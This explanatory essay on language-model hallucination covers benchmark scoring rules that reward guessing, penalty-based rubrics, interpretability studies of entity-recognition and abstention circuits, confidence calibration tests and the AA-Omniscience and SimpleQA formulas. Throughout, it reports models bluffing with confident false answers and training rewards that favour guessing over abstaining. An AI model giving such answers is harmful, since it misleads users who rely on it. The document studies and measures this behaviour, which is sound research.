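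Something similar happens with real models. SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions. When Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on it, o4-mini answered 20.6% of all questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly, while the newer GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly and gave no answer to the rest. The model with nearly four times as many false answers therefore has the higher accuracy. (OpenAI's 2025 summary reports a narrower gap in accuracy, 24% to 22%, and error rates of 75% and 26%.)

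Kalai and colleagues then told both models that only correct answers would earn credit, so they should guess if unsure. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, but its error rate rose to 76.7%. Per 100 questions, it gave about six more correct answers and 56 more wrong ones, so most of its earlier abstentions had been sensible.

To see how common this kind of scoring is, Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four popular leaderboards, as they stood in June 2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". These included GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, which consist of difficult academic questions, and SWE-bench, where a program either passes its tests or fails.

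The tenth benchmark, WildBench, uses language models to grade replies to real users' messages on a scale of 1 to 10. A reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, while a "fair" reply with some factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could easily score lower than a partly invented answer.

The survey is small, covering only ten benchmarks, all of them prominent tests. HELM, the evaluation framework behind one of the leaderboards, also includes a bias test with many questions to which "I don't know" is the correct answer. Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error alongside accuracy, but as Kalai and colleagues point out, calibration error doesn't measure hallucination. A model that answered every question wrongly and reported 0% confidence each time would have no calibration error.

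### Charging for wrong answers

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to deduct points for errors. They pick a confidence threshold *t* and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know". A model with a probability *c* of being right can expect

*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points from answering. Multiplying by 1 − *t*, which is positive, shows that this is above zero when *c*(1 − *t*) is greater than (1 − *c*)*t*. Both sides contain −*ct*, which cancels, and the condition becomes *c* > *t*. Answering pays only when the model is more likely to be right than the threshold requires.

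For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The Nature version has 3, but the 2025 preprint has 2, which would put the break-even point at two-thirds.) The table shows the average score from answering at four levels of confidence.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (*t* = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (*t* = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (*t* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
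| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 20% | 0.20 | −0.60 | −2.20 | −7.00 |

With a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer, a model should answer when it is 80% sure and abstain when it is 60% sure. Without a penalty, it should answer every time.

India's JEE entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT deducted marks for wrong answers, and some hallucination benchmarks do the same. Kalai and colleagues want to add this penalty to the mainstream benchmarks and state it in each question, which they call an open rubric. A model needs to be given the marking scheme to adjust to it, just as a student needs to know the scheme to decide whether a hunch is worth writing down.

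They tried this on SimpleQA in February 2026 with four models then near the frontier. They also gave each model a simple check against hallucination. The model answered each question twice, judged whether its answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The table shows the average scores when the questions didn't mention the scoring.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with check | Score with penalty 1 | Score with penalty 1 and check |
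|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The check lowered accuracy but raised the penalised score for all four models. A developer who compared only accuracy would reject the check, even though it made the models give fewer false answers.

When the questions did state the scoring, the check helped at every penalty, including zero. Abstaining is pointless at zero, and the researchers used a different check there, in which the model chose the better of its two answers. The slight gain at zero is unsurprising, since the model had two answers to choose from instead of one.

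Stating the penalty also helped without the check. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, so these models could evidently abstain more usefully than they did by default.

### Whether benchmark scores shape the models

These experiments show that developers would pick the wrong model if they chose by accuracy. They don't show that benchmark scoring causes hallucination, because none of them involved training a model. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers do choose at least partly by accuracy, because they use benchmark scores to select data, architectures and training methods. This is plausible, since OpenAI and Google both publish results on several of the benchmarks in the survey. But the argument includes no data on how the companies made their decisions.

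Kalai and colleagues write that models are "always in exam mode", but GPT-5-mini is some evidence against this strong version of the claim. It declined 63% of SimpleQA questions and was less accurate than its predecessor as a result. A company that cared only about accuracy scores wouldn't have released it. OpenAI's summary is more careful, saying that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations.

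Scoring could affect models more directly during post-training. If training gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, guessing has a higher expected reward than abstaining at every step, even if no leaderboard exists. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to reward models, which replace human judges during training. If a reward model gives higher scores to long, confident answers, the language model will learn to produce them whether or not they are accurate. The paper cites evidence that language models used as judges give higher scores to longer responses even when those responses contain errors.

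If training rewards matter more than leaderboards, changing the leaderboards will help only when developers also change the rewards. Some researchers have already tried rewarding models for declining to answer. The cleanest test of the scoring argument would be to train two copies of the same model on the same data with different penalties for wrong answers, then count the false answers each gives to unanswerable questions. A large difference would support the argument much better than any survey of benchmarks.

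*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) cites this argument as a reason not to treat a model's answering fewer questions as a failure without also reporting how many of its answers were wrong.

Open rubrics include a confidence threshold, but ordinary users rarely state one, as Kalai and colleagues concede. The critic who asked about *Doctor Fry* didn't say how sure the model had to be before judging the cricket chapter. A model could learn to abstain correctly when a question mentions a 3-point penalty and still bluff when it doesn't.

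A penalty also works only if the model can estimate its chance of being right. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 did poorly at this. With penalties of 3 and 9 stated in the question and no check, all four had negative average scores, so each would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions.

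## Whether a model can tell that it does not know

A model may give a confident false answer because nothing inside it distinguishes the question from those it can answer, so it has no basis for abstaining. Or something inside the model may mark the question as one it can't answer, but have too little effect on the output. Training the model to use information it already has could reduce false answers only in the second case.

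To find out which is right, researchers record a model's internal activity while it processes questions. They also alter that activity and check whether the answers change. Altering the activity is the stronger test, because activity that differs between right and wrong answers might still play no part in producing them.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

In an early study of this kind, *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked small open models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an entity as known to a model if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. They discarded anything in between.

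They then recorded the model's activity at the end of each name and split it into features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes the activity as a combination of a few patterns out of thousands. Across all four types of entity, some features in the middle layers were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. The Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" activated a "known" feature, while the invented "Turquoise Submarine" activated an "unknown" one.

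Next, they turned these features up while asking the chat version of Gemma 2 2B (a model with about 2 billion parameters) 100 questions about unknown entities. With the "unknown" feature turned up, the model declined nearly all of them, and with the "known" feature turned up, it declined slightly less often than it did unaltered. For example, the unaltered model declined a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist, but it invented an answer when the "known" feature was turned up. The changes were large, about twice the normal strength of the activity in those layers, and the effects were weaker in the two bigger models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

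In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a similar mechanism in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, by estimating how much each feature contributed to the others and to the next word. *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises the finding that features for known entities suppress a refusal that is otherwise the default. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the name was unfamiliar, a group of "can't answer" features was active, and the model declined. These features received part of their input from features that are active in any conversation between a user and an assistant, which made declining the default. When the question was about Michael Jordan, his name activated "known answer" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" ones, and the model answered "Basketball".

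Turning up the "known answer" features for Batkin made the model name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Turning them down for Jordan sometimes produced words that suggested uncertainty. But turning up the "unknown name" features alone didn't make the model decline the question about Jordan, so the researchers had found only part of the mechanism.

These models have a signal for completely unfamiliar names that influences whether they answer. But the signal reflects only whether the name is familiar, so it doesn't directly measure whether the model can correctly state the fact the user asked about.

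### When the name is familiar but the fact is missing

The same tracing work includes a false answer that arose without any tampering. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named a famous paper that he didn't write. When they asked about a less famous researcher, it declined. Karpathy's name had activated some of the "known answer" features, though more weakly than Jordan's had, and these suppressed the model's default of declining to answer. When the researchers turned these features down far enough, the model declined the Karpathy question.

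Partial familiarity is risky because the familiar name switches off the default, and the information the model has about the person makes its guess plausible. The paper was in the right field, so a reader could easily believe the answer, whereas a randomly chosen sport for Michael Batkin would be easier to doubt.

In an even clearer case from the forum post, Gemma 2 2B puts the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when answering in Arabic, yet steering the recognition features still works on this answer. The features evidently respond to the tower's familiarity, whether or not the city is right. Ferrando and colleagues' experiment couldn't show much about such cases because they had discarded entities that were neither clearly known nor clearly unknown.

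Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested familiar subjects directly. They gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 unfinished factual sentences, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". To sort the wrong answers by cause, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the sentence. If this changed the model's predictions more than it did for the average correct answer, the error depended on something the model had learned about the subject. They called these errors associated hallucinations, such as saying Obama was born in Chicago, a city that texts often mention with him. They called the other errors unassociated, such as saying the obscure Brenda Johnston was born in Portland.

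They then trained simple classifiers to separate wrong answers from correct ones using the model's internal activity. The usual score is the AUROC, the probability that the classifier rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing at random scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. The best classifier scored 0.93 on Llama's unassociated errors but only 0.69 on its associated errors. The probability that Llama gave to its own answer scored 0.86 on unassociated errors and 0.49, no better than chance, on associated errors.

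The mix of errors also changed with the subject's popularity, which Cheang and colleagues measured by Wikipedia page views. For the least popular subjects, 5% of Llama's answers were correct, 94% were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. For the most popular, 52% were correct, 34% were unassociated errors and 14% were associated errors. Associated errors, which are hard to detect, therefore made up about 1% of the errors on the least popular subjects and 29% of those on the most popular.

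Associated errors resemble correct answers partly because Cheang and colleagues selected errors that depended strongly on the subject's name, as correct answers do. This probably selected confident errors as well. They acknowledge the problem for the attention measurements and point out that altering other parts of the model gave the same pattern. Even so, the scores of 0.93 and 0.69 probably describe the two ends of a continuum.

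The *Doctor Fry* question looks like a case of partial familiarity, because GPT-5.6 Sol had real information about Fry but not about the chapter. This is a guess based on how the answers read, since nobody outside OpenAI can record Sol's internal activity.

### How an answer beats an abstention

Some models may have a signal that a question is unanswerable and still answer it. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which this signal fails to prevent an answer. They tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three sets of questions. The unanswerable ones had no definite answer, came with a passage that didn't contain the answer, or required several steps of reasoning with a necessary document missing.

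Just before a model produces its first word, it has a score for every possible word. Nguyen and colleagues took the highest score among words that could begin an answer and subtracted the highest score among words that could begin an abstention:

Δ = *z*(answer) − *z*(abstention)

A positive Δ indicates that the model is about to answer, and the sign of Δ matched what the models did 97.6% of the time. Δ was usually lower for unanswerable questions, with an average AUROC of 0.81, so the models did process them differently. But Δ was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

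To find the responsible parts, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to every attention head (which moves information between words) and every MLP sublayer (which processes information at one position). They trained the gates to raise Δ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. Then they added pressure to open all the gates and, in a separate run, pressure to close them. They counted a part as responsible if its gate resisted the pressure. In the median model, 5.2% of the parts met this criterion. Those that favoured answering were mostly in earlier layers. Those that favoured abstaining came later, when the answer already had a lead, and they often failed to overturn it.

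Amplifying the late abstention parts up to threefold cut the rate of false answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but it also raised the rate of abstention on answerable ones from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even thousandfold amplification didn't eliminate the false answers.

When the researchers removed the parts that favoured answering, the models unexpectedly switched to answering far more often than to abstaining. They also got worse at separating answerable questions from unanswerable ones, with the AUROC falling by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.07 when the researchers removed the same number of random parts. The parts that favoured answering evidently help the models distinguish the two types of question, so it is too simple to say that one group of parts promotes answering and another opposes it.

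The best evidence that models have more information than they use comes from a small classifier that Nguyen and colleagues trained on the contributions of these parts. The classifier chose correctly between answering and abstaining on 81.4% of all questions, compared with 69.2% for the models' own preferences. It also cut abstentions on answerable questions from 32.0% to 12.7%. On two datasets it hadn't seen, it beat the models' own preferences by an average of 6.9 percentage points, which suggests that it learned more than what unanswerable questions look like in its labelled training data.

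All of this concerns questions that nobody could answer from the supplied material. Nguyen and colleagues exclude wrong answers to answerable questions, the cases where Cheang and colleagues found the signal weakest.

A model can also store a fact that it does not produce when asked. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes questions on which a model internally ranks the correct answer above every wrong candidate, yet never produces it in 1,000 attempts. A tester who looked only at the model's answers would conclude that it lacked the fact.

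### Asking models how confident they are

Users can't inspect a model's activity, but they can ask it how sure it is. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to answer 200 private multiple-choice questions and give a probability that each answer was right. They graded the probabilities with the Brier score, the average of

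(*p* − *y*)²

where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence costs 0.81, while a wrong answer given with 25% confidence costs only about 0.06. Guessing at random among four options and always stating 25% gives an expected score of 0.1875.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103. Five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing with accurately stated confidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was last at 0.367, so a recent release doesn't guarantee good calibration.

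One human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. This looks like a tie with the best models, but the Brier score also rewards accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82.7% of the questions right. If it had stated 82.7% every time, it would have scored 0.827 × 0.173, or 0.143, so varying its confidence improved its score by a bit more than a quarter. The volunteer got 70.5% right, and the same calculation gives 0.208, about twice the actual score. The volunteer was therefore less accurate than Gemini but better at separating right answers from wrong ones. (It was only one person, so this says little about people in general.)

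A quarter of the questions were unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. The best models usually gave about 25% confidence on these, which is the right figure for a random guess. The benchmark's scale defines 25 as a random guess, which may have made this easier. The models also guessed right far more than a quarter of the time, so the answer options may have contained clues. Still, some current models can report that they are guessing on obviously unknowable questions when someone asks for their confidence as a number.

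Models' confidence is much less informative on questions that look answerable. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on questions about documents. In one version of the test, Sol gave 123 answers with a confidence of 90 or more, averaging 98.5, and 82.9% of them were right. In the "buried" version, 118 of 123 answers had a confidence of 90 or more, and 81.4% of those were right. About 22 wrong answers in that version had a confidence of 90 or more and only four had less, so a user who trusted every answer at 90 or above would have missed most of the errors.

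The gap was much wider on research mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, gave a more powerful version, Sol Ultra, 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its average stated chance of resolving a conjecture was 61.7%, but it succeeded on 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, only slightly better than the 0.357 it would have scored by stating 61.7% every time, so its estimates also barely separated the conjectures it could resolve from those it couldn't. Predicting success on an unsolved problem is much harder than judging whether one knows a fact, so this doesn't show that Sol would do as badly on trivia.

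A narrower test, *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), found that stated confidence was a better guide to which model had answered than to whether the answer was right. Claude Fable 5 was slightly more confident when right, with a correlation of 0.12. The correlation was indistinguishable from zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 were more confident when wrong. The task was to identify an author by age, and models may have little basis for judging their own answers to such questions. *Certainty robustness* (2026) used other questions and found that Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were all more confident when right, while only Llama 4 Scout was more confident when wrong.

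Asking a model how sure it is may miss much of the information it has about whether its answer is right, because the confidence it states may have a different source. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state nearly the maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. The spread of probabilities over possible next words separates right answers from wrong ones substantially better than stated confidence does. The paper also cites work by Miao and Ungar showing that a model's internal signal of accuracy and its signal for the confidence it will state point in unrelated directions.

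### Rewarding "I don't know"

If the signal exists but has too little influence, training should be able to strengthen it. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two small models, Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen 3 4B, on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong answer earned −1, and "I don't know" earned *r*, which they varied.

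Like the penalties that Kalai and colleagues propose, each value of *r* implies a confidence level above which answering has a higher expected score than abstaining. Here that level is (1 + *r*)/2. The results are shares of all questions, rounded to whole percentages.

| Reward for "I don't know" | Answer if chance is above | Granite: correct / false / "I don't know" | Qwen: correct / false / "I don't know" |
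|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

With a reward of −0.5 for abstaining, even a random guess among four options does as well on average as abstaining, and neither model abstained. With a reward of 0.3, Granite abstained on every question, which earned it an average of 0.30 points. It would have averaged about 0.32 if it had kept the behaviour it learned at *r* = 0, but such a small difference provides little training signal.

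Qwen did better. Before this training, with "I don't know" available, it answered 65% of questions correctly and 27% falsely, and abstained on 7%. After training with a reward of 0.3, it gave 17 fewer false answers and 17 fewer correct ones per 100 questions. False answers fell from 29% to 18% of the questions it attempted, so the training made it more selective. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points in the table mean very little.

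The method failed on open-ended mathematics problems because Granite almost never abstained on them, and training can't reward an output that never appears. To fix this, Jha and colleagues first trained the model on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". After the reward stage (with *r* = −0.5), false answers fell from 54% of all problems for the untrained model to 26%, and correct answers fell from 46% to 35%. Surprisingly, replacing answers at random worked better than replacing the answers to questions the model had got wrong. Jha and colleagues think the second method did worse because too many of its examples, about 60%, had "I don't know" as the answer.

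Cheang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to decline 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 questions it had got right. On new questions, it declined 82% of those that had produced unassociated errors, 28% of those that had produced associated errors, and 29.5% of those it had previously answered correctly. So on familiar subjects, it was no more likely to decline a question it would get wrong than one it would get right. When trained on associated errors instead, it still declined only 33% of new questions of that kind.

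Plain instructions can have the same side effect. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, told three older OpenAI models to abstain when the evidence was insufficient. GPT-4o's false answers fell from 30% of the 50 questions to none, but it declined one of the ten answerable questions. An automatic check for consistent, well-supported answers let GPT-4o answer all ten. When two sources disagreed, however, the model picked one and consistently gave that source's answer, so the check let through false answers on seven of the ten questions of that type.

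### From small models to the largest

For invented names, very obscure subjects and questions with missing material, the evidence favours the second explanation, that the models have a signal and sometimes answer despite it. For errors about familiar subjects, the first explanation is closer to the truth, because the model's signal mostly reflects whether the subject is familiar and can be misleading.

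It is unclear how much of this applies to the largest models. Nguyen and colleagues repeated their analysis on models with 27 and 35 billion parameters, and the classifier again beat the models' own choices, by 6.3 points on average. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had recognition features like those in Gemma. But Ferrando and colleagues found weaker effects in their larger models. Flagship models also often write intermediate text before answering, and the choice of whether to answer may happen there. Nguyen and colleagues measured the choice before the first word, so their method could miss this.

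The weakness on familiar subjects seems the more likely of the two findings to carry over to larger models. A larger model recognises more names, so fewer questions will trigger its unfamiliar-name signal. It will probably make fewer errors overall, but a larger share of the remaining errors may concern subjects it recognises, as happened with popular subjects in Llama. A test that used only invented names would then overstate how well a large model admits ignorance in ordinary use.

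## Scoring short factual answers and abstentions

Researchers commonly measure how often a model answers wrongly or abstains by asking it thousands of short questions and counting each type of reply. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has run a benchmark of this kind since November 2025. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, the sciences and the humanities. OpenAI's older SimpleQA benchmark works in much the same way.

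The tester writes questions that each have one checkable answer and has the model answer them without search. A grader sorts the replies into correct, partly correct, wrong and abstained, and the scores come from the four totals. The choice of scoring formula can change which model ranks first, even when the replies are the same.

### Writing and asking the questions

People wrote the questions for SimpleQA, while an automated system built on GPT-5 wrote those for AA-Omniscience from official documentation and other authoritative sources. The system revised or dropped any question that had several possible answers or depended on one particular document. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many answers, so the system changed it to a question about a Privy Council case from 2020. It dropped a question about the date of the last change to the Python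 3.13 documentation because the question tested memory of a web page rather than knowledge of Python.

Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert in the field could answer. They tested each one on models from several companies and used the results to keep the set difficult. The scores therefore describe how models behave near the limits of their knowledge, and most people's everyday questions are much easier. They also acknowledge that questions written by GPT-5 might favour models from the same family.

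The models answered every question closed-book, without documents or tools. They were told to give only the answer, with no explanation, and to say clearly if they didn't know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". They weren't told how many points they would lose for a wrong answer.

### Sorting the replies

One question asks for the energy content of coal coke, a fuel made from coal, in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8. A reply of "25" is partly correct, "28.0" is wrong, and "I'm not certain of the exact value" is an abstention.

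With 6,000 questions and dozens of models to test, another language model has to grade the answers. Jackson and colleagues compared the grades given by four candidate models with those given by humans. They chose Gemini 2.5 Flash because its grades matched the human ones most closely, but they don't report how often the two agreed.

The grading instructions aren't entirely consistent. If the correct figure is 100 million, "100.2 million" is graded correct, but if it is 28 million, "28.1 million" is only partly correct because it has more detail than the question needs. "1.5" is graded wrong for software version 1.5.0, while "25" is partly correct for 24.8. These distinctions affect the scores because a wrong answer loses a point and a partly correct one doesn't.

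Hedged guesses are a bigger problem when measuring misleading answers. In one of the grader's examples, a model states that it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment about fake barns, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. This counts as an abstention, although Ginet is correct. By the same rule, "I don't know, but it could have been Goldman" would presumably also count as an abstention, although Goldman is wrong. That is reasonable if only confident errors count as hallucinations, but a listener may remember the wrong name without the hedge.

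### The formulas

Suppose a model gives *c* correct answers, *p* partly correct answers, *i* incorrect answers and *a* abstentions. The main scores are

accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

index = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

The index runs from −100 to 100, and zero means the model gave as many wrong answers as correct ones. It deducts one point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%. Unlike the other two scores, the hallucination rate excludes questions the model answered correctly from its denominator. It is the percentage of the remaining questions that the model answered wrongly.

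OpenAI's GPT-5.5 shows how accuracy, hallucination rate and the index are related. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* listed the model with an accuracy of 57% and an index of 20, and the announcement of the results put its hallucination rate at 86% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Out of every 100 questions, the model did not answer 43 correctly, and it gave wrong answers to 86% of those, or about 37. Subtracting the 37 wrong answers from the 57 correct ones gives the published index of 20. Only about six replies in 100 were abstentions or partly correct answers.

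*GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the rate more precisely, as 85.53%. It lists this rate under the model's "high" reasoning setting, whereas Artificial Analysis lists it under the next level up, "xhigh". The arithmetic fits xhigh, since 57% accuracy and a rate of 85.53% give an index of 20.2.

### How the formula changes the ranking

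The same calculation can be reversed to give accuracy as (*I* + *r*)/(1 + *r*), where *I* is the index divided by 100 and *r* is the hallucination rate. The table uses this formula to reconstruct the results of two of GPT-5.5's rivals in April 2026. All figures are rounded.

| Original AA-Omniscience, April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, per 100 questions | 57 | 55 | 46 |
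| Wrong, per 100 questions | 37 | 22 | 20 |
| Partly correct or abstained, per 100 questions | 6 | 22 | 35 |
| Index | 20 | 33 | 26 |
| Hallucination rate | 86% | 50% | 36% |
| Wrong, as a share of correct and wrong answers | 39% | 29% | 30% |

GPT-5.5 has the highest accuracy of the three, Gemini has the highest index, and Claude has the lowest hallucination rate. Grok 4.20 has the lowest hallucination rate of any model on the list, at 17%. Gemini overtakes GPT-5.5 once the penalty for a wrong answer is little more than a tenth of a point, but Claude would overtake Gemini only once the penalty reached somewhere between 3 and 4.5 points.

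A model can have a low hallucination rate and still give more wrong answers than correct ones. In the first results, from November 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate, 26%, and an accuracy of 16%, so it gave about 22 wrong answers and 16 correct ones per 100 questions. (The launch article, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), gives the rate as 28% in one place and 26% in another, and Jackson and colleagues give 26%.) Grok 4 had a much higher rate, 64%, but gave about 39 correct answers and 39 wrong ones.

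The rate can get worse as a model learns more. Suppose a model gets 60 questions right and 20 wrong and abstains on 20, so its hallucination rate is 50%. If it then learns the answers to the 20 questions it abstained on, it gets 80 right and 20 wrong, and its rate rises to 100% even though its wrong answers haven't changed.

At the opposite extreme, suppose a very small model gets five of every 100 questions right, gives one wrong answer and abstains on the other 94. Its hallucination rate is about 1%, although it can answer hardly any questions. The low rate doesn't show that the model identified the questions it couldn't answer, because the grader counts an empty reply as an abstention. A model that often failed to produce any answer would also have a low rate.

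Jackson and colleagues point out that the index has a milder version of this problem. A model that declined every question would score zero, which would have put it fourth out of the 36 models they tested. The model that answered least still attempted 42% of the questions. Larger models tended to have higher accuracy but not consistently lower hallucination rates.

The models' ranking also varies by subject. In the first results, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index overall and led in law, software engineering and the humanities, but GPT-5.1 led in business and Grok 4 led in health and science. Grok 4 Fast came sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics.

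### The same formulas on SimpleQA

OpenAI's 2025 comparison of o4-mini and GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA uses models that are now outdated, but it shows the formula's effect even more clearly. The first three rows of the table come from OpenAI's summary, with abstentions as the remainder. The other rows are calculated from those three.

| SimpleQA, 2025 | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, out of all questions | 24% | 22% |
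| Wrong, out of all questions | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained, out of all questions | 1% | 52% |
| Index | −51 | −4 |
| Hallucination rate | 99% | 33% |
| Correct, out of attempted questions | 24% | 46% |
| F-score | 24% | 30% |

The older model has higher accuracy but does worse on every other measure. However, GPT-5-mini was still wrong on more than half of the questions it attempted, so a hallucination rate of 33% makes its answers seem more reliable than they were.

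The F-score in the last row is one of SimpleQA's own measures. It is the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempted questions that the model got right, which simplifies to

*F* = 2*C* / (1 + *A*)

where *C* is the share of all questions that the model answered correctly and *A* is the share it attempted. Adding one more attempt with a probability *q* of being right raises the top of the fraction by an average of 2*q* units and the bottom by one unit. The attempt therefore improves the score when *q* is above *F*/2. For GPT-5-mini, with an F-score of about 0.30, any guess with more than a 15% chance of being right would help. The index has a threshold of 50%, whatever the model's current score. Jackson and colleagues chose it over the F-score because they wanted to penalise wrong guesses more heavily.

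### Current scores

Artificial Analysis replaced the original test with version 1.1 in October 2026. According to its published methodology, the new version has 3,000 questions. The company removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had made public, added new questions, and corrected ones that were ambiguous or had errors. Scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

At the start of November 2026, the leaders on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* were:

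| Version 1.1 | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net score (the new name for the index) | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 | Claude Fable 5.1, 46 |
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1 (max effort), 68% | Claude Fable 5.1 (xhigh effort), 67% | Claude Opus 5.5 (xhigh effort), 66% |
| Hallucination rate | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 11% | Command A+, 14% |

Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59 of every 100 questions right and 5 wrong, judging from the published figures. Claude Fable 5.1 got about 68 right and 22 wrong, which gives it a hallucination rate of about 69%. Fable gave about nine more correct answers than Carbon but 17 more wrong ones, so which is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version might deduct only half a point for each wrong answer. With that penalty, Carbon would score about 56 and Fable about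 57.

Gemini 4 Argon's rate of 4% is very low, but it isn't among the top three on net score, so its net score can't be higher than about 46. Its accuracy is therefore no more than about 49%, and nearly half of its replies, or more, must have been abstentions or partly correct answers. Argon may well have answered many questions correctly, but a model that declined nearly everything could have an equally low rate.

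The two-point gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 is probably too small to mean much. With 3,000 questions, the choice of questions alone gives Fable's net score a standard error of about 1.5 points. Variation between runs adds less uncertainty. When Jackson and colleagues repeated the original test ten times on a sample of models, the standard deviation of each model's index was below 0.005, or half a point if they used a scale from −1 to 1.

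Models have improved a good deal since the test began. On the original version, the highest index in the first results was 4.8. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Gemini 3 Pro then reached 13, mainly through higher accuracy. By April 2026 the highest was 33. The 54 on version 1.1 can't be compared directly with that score, but an easier test is unlikely to explain the higher top scores, since Artificial Analysis notes that most models score lower on the new version.

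### Faulty answer keys and grading errors

If the answer key is wrong, a model that gives the right answer loses a point. Suppose 2% of the keys are wrong and a model with perfect knowledge answers every question. Its measured accuracy is 98%, but its hallucination rate is 100%, because that rate is the number of answers marked wrong divided by the total of wrong answers and abstentions, and the model never abstains. The hallucination rate becomes less trustworthy as accuracy rises, since questions with wrong keys make up a growing share of its denominator.

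Version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience corrects some faulty questions in the original, though Artificial Analysis doesn't say how many. SimpleQA also has a corrected version, SimpleQA Verified. A tester should use the corrected version of either benchmark and should not compare its scores with scores from the original.

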